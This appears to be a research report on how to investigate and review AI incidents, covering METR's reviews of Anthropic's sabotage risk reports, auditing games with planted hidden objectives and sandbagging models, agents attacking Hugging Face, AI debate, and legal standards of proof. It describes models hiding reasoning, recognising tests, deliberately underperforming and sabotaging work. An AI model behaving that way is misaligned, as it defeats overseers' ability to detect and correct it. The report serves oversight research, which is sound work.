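### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has carried out several of these steps on Anthropic's risk reports. Those reports cover future risks rather than incidents, so METR had no record of events to check the conclusions against. Its method of breaking down an argument would also work on an incident report.

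In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions it takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. They based this on three general claims: the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

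Two teams reviewed the argument in parallel. Anthropic's stress-testing team had all the information available to the authors, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the project. The team checked the facts and analyzed many of the results itself. METR had an unredacted draft, could question staff, and saw the internal team's draft review. Seeing that review helped METR find problems but made the two reviews less independent.

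METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rates each claim separately for its reasoning, the information behind it and whether METR agrees. It also grades objections as minor, significant or critical, where "critical" means likely to change the main conclusion.

METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing about misbehaviour in its chain of thought. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. The authors then revised parts of the report. METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it managed only one interview, in which it found no substantial inconsistencies.

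Over several drafts, METR's objections fell from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant. Both teams agreed the risk was very low or low, but METR still thought the model might act on bad goals without writing anything about them. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every objection, and published their report with both reviews instead of waiting for agreement. The stakes were lower than they would be after an incident, because Anthropic's safety policy did not yet depend on the report (Anthropic, 2025).

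METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers the newer Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked for more information on over two dozen points. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but judged several supporting claims weak. For example, it was unsure that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, because the model might have recognised the tests as artificial and had misbehaved in ways they did not catch. METR was more confident in the overall conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

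METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so the response of an employee who put the chance at 49% would have counted as evidence of low risk. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%.

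Five of the 16 employees had first given higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's own March review had repeated the mistake by saying that all five had changed their answers to no.

METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and months of public use suggested that the model could not automate research.

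| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk under review | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Research automated by Opus 4.6 |
| Did METR agree with the conclusion? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Was the evidence in the report enough? | Yes, with some doubts | Partly; several supporting claims were weak | No |
| Objections after revisions | Fell from 23 to 12 | 2 significant and 6 minor objections removed | 1 significant and 1 minor objection removed, in anticipation of changes |

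Reviewers of an incident report can make the same distinction between whether a finding is true and whether the report establishes it. If the investigators supported a finding badly but another company's logs confirm it, the reviewers should state both facts.

### Evidence on assigned dissent

Organisations often ask someone to play devil's advocate, arguing against a view whether or not that person disagrees with it. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than expert advice that nobody challenged.

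People who really disagree seem to be more useful than people assigned to argue the other side. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that sincere dissenters prompted more and better ideas than any of three kinds of devil's advocate. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar difference in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and managers. Groups that agreed from the start preferred information that supported their choice. Genuine disagreement within the group reduced this bias more than an assigned critic did.

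These experiments involved short discussions, so they are indirect evidence about reviews that last weeks. They still suggest choosing a reviewer who already doubts the findings. OpenAI sincerely disagreed about the motive for the July attack, but it also had an interest in the outcome.

Intelligence analysts try to get a similar benefit from analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), developed by Richards Heuer of the CIA. An analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence in a table, marks which evidence is inconsistent with which explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. In the July case, the agents could calculate the flags themselves, which would count against the idea that they attacked Hugging Face to steal the flags. Their interest in other agents' runs would fit both explanations, so it would not help an analyst choose between them.

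Trials of ACH have been disappointing. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami gave 50 analysts a problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated. Analysts trained in ACH were better at judging which information was useful, but their final estimates were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who used no set method. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then combined them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%.

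Dhami, Belton and Mandel reported in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019) that trained analysts did not follow all the steps of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). They found mixed evidence on whether ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An earlier experiment by Lehner and colleagues, *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), was closer to an incident investigation because it used evidence about an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. In that experiment, ACH reduced the bias only among people without professional experience of intelligence analysis.

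A table of rival explanations can help readers follow an argument, but it doesn't by itself make the conclusion more reliable. Reviewers could also separately estimate the probability of each explanation before they discuss the case.

### How reviews fail

Reviewers can't find errors in data they never see. In March, METR repeated the mistake about the survey because it relied on Anthropic's description of the answers. Even in May, it received only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it couldn't tell how much pressure the employees had felt. In October 2025, Anthropic had recruited employees for METR's interviews through an open call for volunteers, who may have differed from employees who didn't volunteer. METR could also contact other employees privately, which was a better safeguard. After an incident, reviewers could draw their own random sample from a complete list of runs,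 so that the investigators don't choose what the reviewers see.

A review can also look strict but be too gentle, if the reviewers raise dozens of small objections without challenging the main finding. The number of objections is therefore a poor measure of a review. So is the number that disappear during revision, because the authors may have improved the report or the reviewers may have relented. METR addressed this in 2026 by publishing reviews of both the original and the revised versions, and it recommends that readers use the review of the original.

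In October 2025, METR also asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out to be wrong. This helps reviewers know where to concentrate and makes a long list of trivial objections easier to recognise as a distraction.

Red-teaming has a different weakness, which is that readers remember a vivid example and forget how many attempts it took. In later tests by UK AISI, Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6. That could mean 2% against 1% or 80% against 40%, and the comparison covers only a small number of scenarios that the testers designed. Collections of real incidents can mislead in the same way. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. If these came from a thousand runs, the rate would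 be 4.4%, but if they came from a hundred million, it would be less than one in two million. Testers and investigators can help readers by giving the number of runs with every example.

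## How investigation and adversarial review compare

No published study appears to have used both independent investigation and adversarial review on the same AI incident and checked which came closer to the truth. Real incidents rarely allow such a check, because nobody knows the true answer. For example, OpenAI and METR still describe the main motive for the July attack differently, and no third source can settle the difference. Researchers could instead stage an incident in a test network. They would know what the agent did and why, so they could score both methods on the same case.

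Until someone does this, the evidence is indirect. It comes from experiments using models with planted faults, mock legal disputes and debates between AI models, where the experimenters know the right answer. They can show whether a condition, such as both sides having seen the evidence, helps people find the truth, but not how often either design would be wrong about a real incident.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) comes closer than most because it starts from real cases. AI agents collected reports of 253 incidents. Further checks confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 (30% of the total) after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Agents can also be blamed in headlines for a person's mistake. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation attributed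 the deletion to human error.

The project also tested an AI reviewer, a model from a different vendor that looked for faults in the incident replicas. It rejected all 8 faulty replicas, but also 11 of the 18 sound ones. So 8 of its 19 objections (42%) were right, and all seven replicas it passed were sound. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the share of faulty replicas it would catch runs from 63% to 100%. A reviewer like this can help investigators decide what to recheck, but someone still has to judge each objection.

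### Games with a known answer

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden trait and other people try to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a game run by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring used in training, then to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective.

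The three teams that found it could examine the model's weights and training data. The fourth team, which did not find it, could only exchange messages with the model. The successful methods included searching the training data and getting the model to write text outside its usual role as an assistant. Teams also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but only one team had the lower level of access, so its failure could also reflect a difference in skill.

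Four later projects changed the investigators, the models or both:

- In July 2025, Anthropic described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* an AI investigator that played the same game with chat, training-data search and interpretability tools.
- Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, added innocent models. Two of their five models were "sandbaggers", which deliberately underperformed in tests, and the other three were harmless.
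- Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, mixed two harmless models with three that sabotaged Anthropic's work and made no trained effort to hide it.
- Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had learned not to confess.

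| Game | Investigator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | Three found the objective |
| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | One AI agent | Found the same objective in 13% of runs |
| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | Many AI agents with pooled findings | Found it in 42% |
| Taylor and colleagues | People who could not train the models | Classified 1 of 5 models correctly |
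| Taylor and colleagues | The same people, allowed to train the models | Classified 2 of 5 correctly |
| Treutlein and colleagues | An AI agent alone | Exposed 1 of 3 saboteurs |
| Treutlein and colleagues | An AI agent and a human auditor | Classified 5 of 5 correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | An AI agent with chat only | Found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | An AI agent with the best extra tool | Found it in 58.0% |

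The percentages aren't directly comparable because the tasks and scoring differ. Anthropic also developed its AI investigator on the game it used for the test, which may have inflated the 13% and 42%. Sheshadri and colleagues let their agent make ten guesses and counted a run as a success if any was right. An incident report that listed ten possible causes would not normally count as having found the cause.

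#### False accusations

The investigators in the sandbagging game did worse than random guessing, which would classify 2.5 of the five models correctly on average. At first they thought each of the three harmless models was more than 90% likely to be sandbagging. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers.

The opposing team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. The team had also given two of the harmless models odd habits as decoys. One overused double negatives, and the other sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning.

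Access to training let the investigators identify Cedar as a sandbagger. After they trained it on a single correct answer, its score rose sharply, which indicated that it had been able to do the task all along. They raised their estimate that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. But the same training sometimes also improved harmless models, and the investigators ran out of time to try it on the one task where the other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed. They had correctly flagged Oak in the first phase but then wrongly lowered their estimate to 49%.

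Marks and colleagues included no harmless models, so their game could not measure false accusations. Incident investigators also risk making them, because once people know that an agent broke into a server, anything else strange in its transcript can look like part of the same plan.

#### Evidence lost in summaries

The human auditor in the sabotage game correctly classified all five models in less than two hours. Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time. The AI agent had already generated roughly 2,100 test transcripts, and its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage. But for two of the three saboteurs, the overall report didn't mention the sabotage, and their average scores didn't stand out from those of the harmless models. The auditor found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

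Any investigation that relies on AI summaries could lose evidence in the same way. METR and Redwood had no time to read much of the analysis for three of their 12 searches in July, so they could have missed any important evidence in those transcripts. The sabotage game was also fairly easy, because a saboteur that concealed its actions would leave fewer obvious transcripts.

#### More access, worse answers

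The auditing agents built by Sheshadri and colleagues often failed to benefit from extra tools. Tools for reading a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess. The best tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts and needed no access to the internals of the model being audited.

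In two thirds of the runs that offered a tool for making a model continue raw text, the agents never used it. Other agents relied too much on ready-made summaries of earlier tests. They questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without the summaries, and half of them spent their questions on ideas from the summaries. In another case, a sparse autoencoder revealed features related to programming competitions, but the agent didn't guess that the model was cheating on programming tests.

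The investigator in these runs was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and stronger models may use such tools better. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that giving an investigator more access will lead to a better conclusion. Investigators also have to know which hypothesis the evidence could test.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found unexpected behaviour in real use and changed parts of the prompt to see what had caused it. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of those changes. Agents with tools for reading a model's internal activity predicted no better than agents that had only read the transcript. For now, an investigator who can rerun a model with a changed prompt can test an explanation better than one who can only look inside the model.

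All these games concern a model's tendencies, so they are relevant to why a system acted as it did and whether it might do so again. None of them tests whether investigators can work out which of a thousand agents ran a certain command on a certain day. Investigators in the games could also question the model as often as time allowed, which METR and Redwood could not do with the main model in July.

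### Adversarial and judge-led procedure in law

Courts have long used both approaches to find facts. In an adversarial procedure, each party gathers and presents its own evidence, and a judge or jury decides between them. In an inquisitorial procedure, the judge or another official leads the search. An independent investigation resembles an inquisitorial procedure, while a review by people who attack the findings borrows from the adversarial kind. The analogy is loose because METR, for example, had no client who would gain if Anthropic's risk report were wrong.

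The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began testing adversarial and inquisitorial procedures in the 1970s. *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (Crombag, 2003) reports that such experiments seemed to favour the adversarial procedure for establishing facts and countering bias. Participants also preferred it, whichever system they were used to. That preference may help people accept a verdict, but it doesn't show that the verdict is accurate.

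In one experiment, Thibaut, Walker and Allan Lind had law students play lawyers who could buy facts about a case. When the early facts went against their client, students in the adversarial procedure searched harder than those with a neutral role. The extra searching protected the weaker side but made the evidence look more balanced than the full set of facts was.

#### Who knows about the hidden fact

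Block and colleagues (2000) compared how often judge-led questioning and an adversarial procedure revealed a damaging fact that one party was hiding. Judge-led questioning revealed it more often when the other party had no hint of it. The adversarial procedure did better when the other party had a clue, because that party then knew what to ask about.

This is the most relevant legal result for an AI incident, because at first the developer is often the only party with the transcripts. An outside critic may not know that a message board exists, and so may not ask for a copy. But the victim's logs can provide a clue. When OpenAI and Hugging Face compared records on 20 July, the hostname of OpenAI's package service linked two investigations that neither company could have linked alone.

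If this result carries over to AI incidents, a neutral investigator with broad access should first establish what records exist. Critics become more useful after that, when they know enough to ask about specific gaps. However, the experiment used simplified disputes, and an investigator who can see only what the developer offers lacks a judge's main advantage, the power to demand evidence.

#### Paying people to argue each side

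Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave an economic argument for opposing advocates. In a simplified version, evidence for and against a change cancels out, and a neutral investigator receives a reward only if the evidence changes the decision. Let *x* be the chance that a search on one side finds something. An investigator who searches one side receives the reward with probability *x*. For an investigator who searches both sides, exactly one search has to succeed, which has a probability of

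2x(1 − x)

If *x* is 0.3, the second search raises the chance of a reward from 30% to 42%. If *x* is 0.6, it lowers the chance from 60% to 48%, so the investigator does better to stop after the first. Two advocates don't have this problem, because each searches for evidence for one side and gains only if that side wins.

The argument applies best to investigators who profit from a striking conclusion, and less well to those with a fixed salary and a reputation for accuracy. Advocates also have a reason to hide evidence against their own side, and the developer is best placed to do so.

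Cross-examination may not solve the problem of withheld information. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, by Fluet and Lanzi, models a questioner who tries to persuade a court that the opponent has withheld relevant information. In the model, this questioning makes the court's decisions worse unless there are suitable safeguards. Reviewers of an incident report can easily allege that a developer is hiding something, so they should say which record they think is missing and what it would show.

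#### What silence can prove

A decision-maker can also learn from evidence that a party fails to produce. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears both parties. In its model, hearing the parties is better even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. The arbitrator can put the burden of proof on the party more likely to have the evidence and count that party's silence against it.

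An invented example shows how much silence can reveal. Suppose a developer claims that a user told its agent to attack a server, and the claim starts with a 50% chance of being true. If the claim is true, the developer can prove it with probability *r*. If the developer produces no proof, the chance that the claim is true falls to

(1 − r) / (2 − r)

A developer with nearly complete logs might have an *r* of 0.9, so its silence would reduce the chance to 9%. A developer with few logs might have an *r* of 0.2, and its silence would reduce the chance only to 44%. The rule could therefore reward a developer for keeping poor records. To prevent this, a regulator would have to count missing required logs against the developer as well.

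People may not draw such conclusions in practice. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, studied cases in which the decisive facts stayed hidden and found that participants did not reason as Shin's model predicts. Those in the adversarial procedure were more inclined to divide the disputed amount equally. Equal division may be tolerable in a dispute about money, but a finding halfway between two accounts of an attack could be wrong in every detail.

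#### Unequal evidence and money

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, describe the choice between the two procedures as a trade-off between the parties' better information and the judge's neutrality. Neither procedure is always better. In their model, the adversarial court compares the most favourable evidence from each side, and the inquisitorial court averages a sample.

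Unequal access to evidence skews the result of adversarial review. Suppose each piece of evidence suggests a level of blame for the developer, these levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the right answer is 50. Each side presents the piece that most favors it, and the judge takes the midpoint of the two. The last column gives the average result.

| Pieces held by the developer | Pieces held by the critic | Developer's best | Critic's best | Midpoint |
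|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 25.5 |

The developer in the second row is judged too leniently even though it falsifies nothing. An average taken from a random sample of records would be unbiased, whoever stored them. But the 285 transcripts that METR and Redwood used on their second visit were not a random sample, because OpenAI had selected them for signs of the intrusion.

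Money can have a similar effect. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) presents a model in which the adversarial procedure achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But the state-controlled procedure may still be better, because the parties' wealth limits how much they can spend on investigation. Few people harmed by an AI agent could pay for a search on the scale of METR's.

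### AI debate before a judge

Researchers have also tested adversarial procedure with AI models as the opposing sides. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides which is right. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They often assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so that the judge can't just trust it. Consultancy resembles an incident where the only account comes from a developer that may be wrong.

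Early results favoured debate when the judge lacked important information. Khan and colleagues (2024) had models argue about a story the judge could not read. Human judges reached the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker AI judges did so 76% of the time, compared with 48%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a 2026 paper on how people check a model's answers, cites a reason why a single adviser can mislead.

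*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that many of the judges' errors in human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A more capable consultant made this worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and images, using weaker AI models as judges. Debate still beat consultancy, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that the gains were smaller in these areas. When the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

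Two newer studies measured what judges believed before and after the arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used unfamiliar topics in science and technology.

| Study | Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
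|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41.3% to 57.6% | 51.3% to 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% to 78.9% | 84.4% to 76.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT‑5.2 | 84.8% to 90.4% | Not tested |

Debate helped people in both studies, and a single adviser did not. Even after this improvement, the final answers behind the 57.6% figure may have been no better than guesses, because the percentages imply 92 judges, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 68%. The results for AI judges were mixed, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 after debate could be due to chance. The AI judges tested are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, which might judge better.

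#### Several judges

Carro and colleagues also tested groups of judges. When human judges' votes were weighted by confidence, the group was right 65.3% of the time after a debate, up from 45.8% before it. Discussion after the debate did not make individual judges more accurate.

Discussion sometimes made groups of AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to give in, and in groups of identical models they abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. But in groups of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

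Reviewers of an incident report can apply this with little effort by recording their own conclusions before they discuss the case. Investigators who use several analysis agents should also run them on different models, because METR and Redwood's second analysis agent ran on the same model as the first and made the same misjudgement.

#### Cooperation before argument

Opposing sides may also do better if they try to resolve their disagreement before going to a judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proves that, in its model, this works better than competitive debate if the judge is weak and each side's confidence roughly matches how often it is right.

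Suppose two advisers agree on 80% of questions after discussion, and 90% of their agreed answers are right. The judge settles the remaining 20% with an accuracy of 55%. The overall accuracy is

0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.83

A judge who had to settle every question with 55% accuracy would do much worse. The weakness is that the judge doesn't check the answers the advisers agree on. If both advisers rely on the same incomplete transcripts, they may agree on the same mistake, so the close match between OpenAI's and METR's timelines is weaker confirmation than it looks.

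#### When only one side has read the evidence

In the experiments where the story was hidden from the judge, both debaters could read it. If one cited a misleading passage, the other could point to a better one. A critic who can't see a developer's transcripts can find contradictions and unsupported claims in the report, but can't produce the passage that would prove the developer wrong. The judge then depends on one informed adviser, much as in consultancy.

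METR repeated Anthropic's mistake about the employee survey because it had seen only a description of the answers. Sharing the answers from the start would have made the review more adversarial in substance, even if everyone remained polite.

### Which design suits which question

An independent investigation is better suited to questions about past events, and red-teaming to questions about what a system tends to do. Explaining an incident requires both. The table is a judgement based on the experimental results and the July investigation, not the result of a trial that compared the two methods directly.

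| Question | Best design | Access needed | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which system was it? | Independent investigation | The developer's run records and the victim's logs | Identifying a model by tools that other models could use |
| What did it do? | Independent investigation, then adversarial review of the findings | Full transcripts and a separate record to check them against, for investigators and reviewers alike | Treating selected or incomplete records as complete |
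| Why did it do it? | Independent investigation to propose explanations, then red-teaming to test them | The original model, prompts and tools in working order, plus training records for deeper causes | Accepting the first plausible explanation or the model's own |
| How likely is it to do it again? | Red-teaming the system | The same model version, realistic conditions and enough computing power for many runs | Testing the wrong conditions, or counting harmless oddities as misbehaviour |

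## Standards of proof and the wording of findings

A standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before an investigator states a finding as fact. Two investigators can agree about the evidence and still report different findings if they apply different standards.

### Three standards

Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. American lawyers call this standard the "preponderance of the evidence" and English lawyers the "balance of probabilities". Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which judges generally decline to express as a percentage. Some American claims need "clear and convincing" evidence, which lies between the two. Under Florida law, the jury in the Tesla case could award punitive damages only if the evidence met that intermediate standard.

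The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the "probable cause" of an accident. It attaches no percentage to the term, which is unrelated to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. In its report on TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing 230 people, the NTSB concluded that fuel vapour in a wing tank had exploded. It could not determine with certainty what had ignited the vapour, but it considered a short circuit outside the tank the most likely of the sources it had evaluated.

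The most likely of several explanations can still have a probability below 50%. The table shows whether an investigator's estimates would meet each standard, using 95% for "beyond reasonable doubt" only as an illustration.

| Best explanation | Next best | Most likely candidate | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 35% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 80% | 15% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
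| 98% | 1% | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The right standard depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that a finding is true, *F* the harm from stating it if it is false, and *M* the harm from leaving it out if it is true. Stating the finding has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and leaving it out has an expected cost of pM. Stating it is better when

p > F / (F + M)

If a false finding and a missed one are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a false finding is ten times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 91%. When the aim is prevention, missing a cause is often the worse mistake. If adding a filter to an agent costs a ninth as much as another incident would, a 10% chance that the missing filter was the cause is enough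 to justify adding it.

Regulators use different standards at different stages. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident once the provider has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a "reasonable likelihood" of one. A regulator that wants to fine the provider later will normally need stronger evidence.

A change of purpose can also change what someone has to prove. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compared the July attack with the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread across the early internet. The evidence that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face is overwhelming, but the Act's main offences require intent or knowledge, so prosecutors would have to prove a person's state of mind beyond reasonable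 doubt. Robert Morris released his program deliberately, whereas OpenAI had set up its test to keep the agents off the internet. In a civil claim for negligence, Hugging Face would need to show only that, more likely than not, OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care and that this failure had caused damage. The warning that OpenAI's staff investigated on 27 June would help with that claim but do little to prove that anyone intended the attack.

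### Board reports in US lawsuits

Federal law bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over that accident. Under the NTSB's rules, the ban applies to the report that the board's members adopt, including its finding of probable cause. Lawyers may use the factual reports of individual investigators. NTSB staff may testify about facts they learned during the investigation but may not give expert opinions.

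The bar exists mainly because a jury might defer to an official conclusion instead of reaching its own. The NTSB does not hold trials, and people affected by its findings cannot cross-examine its witnesses. The bar also lets the board name the most likely cause without deciding who pays, and it may make companies more willing to share what they know. But injured people have to pay experts to establish a cause that the board may already have found.

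A new board for AI incidents would need a similar provision, because without a specific bar a court could admit the board's findings in a civil case. Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. But in civil cases they make an exception for factual findings from a legally authorised public investigation, unless the other side shows that the findings are untrustworthy.

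No such bar applies to the METR and Redwood report on the July attack, but the report doesn't qualify for the exception, because neither organisation is a public office. A lawyer could more easily use it to decide which records to demand from OpenAI.

### Logs and AI analysis in US courts

To use a log in a US federal court, a party must first authenticate it. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, this means producing enough evidence for a jury to conclude that the log is what the party claims. For the output of a machine, the party can describe the process that produced it and show that the process gives accurate results. Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify machine records and copied files in writing instead of testifying. Experts usually verify copied files by comparing hashes.

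Authenticating a log doesn't establish that everything in it is true. An OpenAI transcript could be genuine and still contain a tool result that an agent had falsified. Critics say Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9), the provision on machine output, confuses whether a record is genuine with whether its contents are true. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 to see what would happen if the provision were removed. An October 2025 memo to the rules committee warned that removing it might make simple machine-generated evidence harder to authenticate.

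Even within one trial, the judge and jury apply different standards. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) proposed a rule generally requiring a party to prove by a preponderance the facts that make evidence admissible, a standard the Supreme Court had already set in 1987. To show that evidence is relevant, the party would need only to persuade the judge that a jury could reasonably find the evidence makes an important fact more or less probable.

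The committee also spent three years on AI-generated evidence. When a human expert relies on an AI analysis, Rule 702 requires sufficient data and reliable methods. Whether the rule applies is less clear when a party offers the output directly, or through a witness who ran the program without knowing how it works. Lawyers can't cross-examine a program, and its errors may be hard to see.

Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to AI output of this kind. Under the May 2026 draft, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

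Some public commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, considered it too broad.

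Rule 707 is not in force. Furman's committee decided on 7 May not to advance it, and the committee above sent the draft back for further study in June. A small conference on it was due in autumn 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

The draft would probably treat two kinds of evidence from the July investigation differently. A log of tool calls is a record, so the party offering it would mainly have to authenticate it. The count of about 700 attackers is closer to expert opinion, because it depends on an AI model's classification of transcripts. If an investigator testified to that count as an expert witness, Rule 702 would already apply, and opposing lawyers would probably ask for the classifier's error rates, which the investigators did not publish.

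### The English presumption about computers

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Someone who disputes its output has to point to a possible fault before the other side must prove that the computer worked. From the mid-1980s, prosecutors had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it impractical, and the courts returned to the older presumption.

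The presumption became controversial because of Horizon, accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 post office operators of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in the software could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions in 2024.

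Both the presumption and the Post Office's failure to disclose faults contributed to these convictions. The two problems made each other worse because defendants had to point to a fault in the software, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that could have revealed one.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases that a computer was working properly. One option is to restore the old requirement that prosecutors prove it was. Opponents worry that this would burden every case that involves a routine digital record. It might also achieve little, because under the old law a witness with limited technical knowledge could often vouch for the system.

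A group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall has proposed early disclosure instead. A party that relies on a computer would first hand over its records of known errors, changes and security audits. It would have to prove that the evidence was reliable only if those records raised doubts. The proposal would suit disputes about AI agents, because the developer usually knows of faults that outsiders could not find, but it would work only if the developer had kept the records.

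### Counting the same evidence twice

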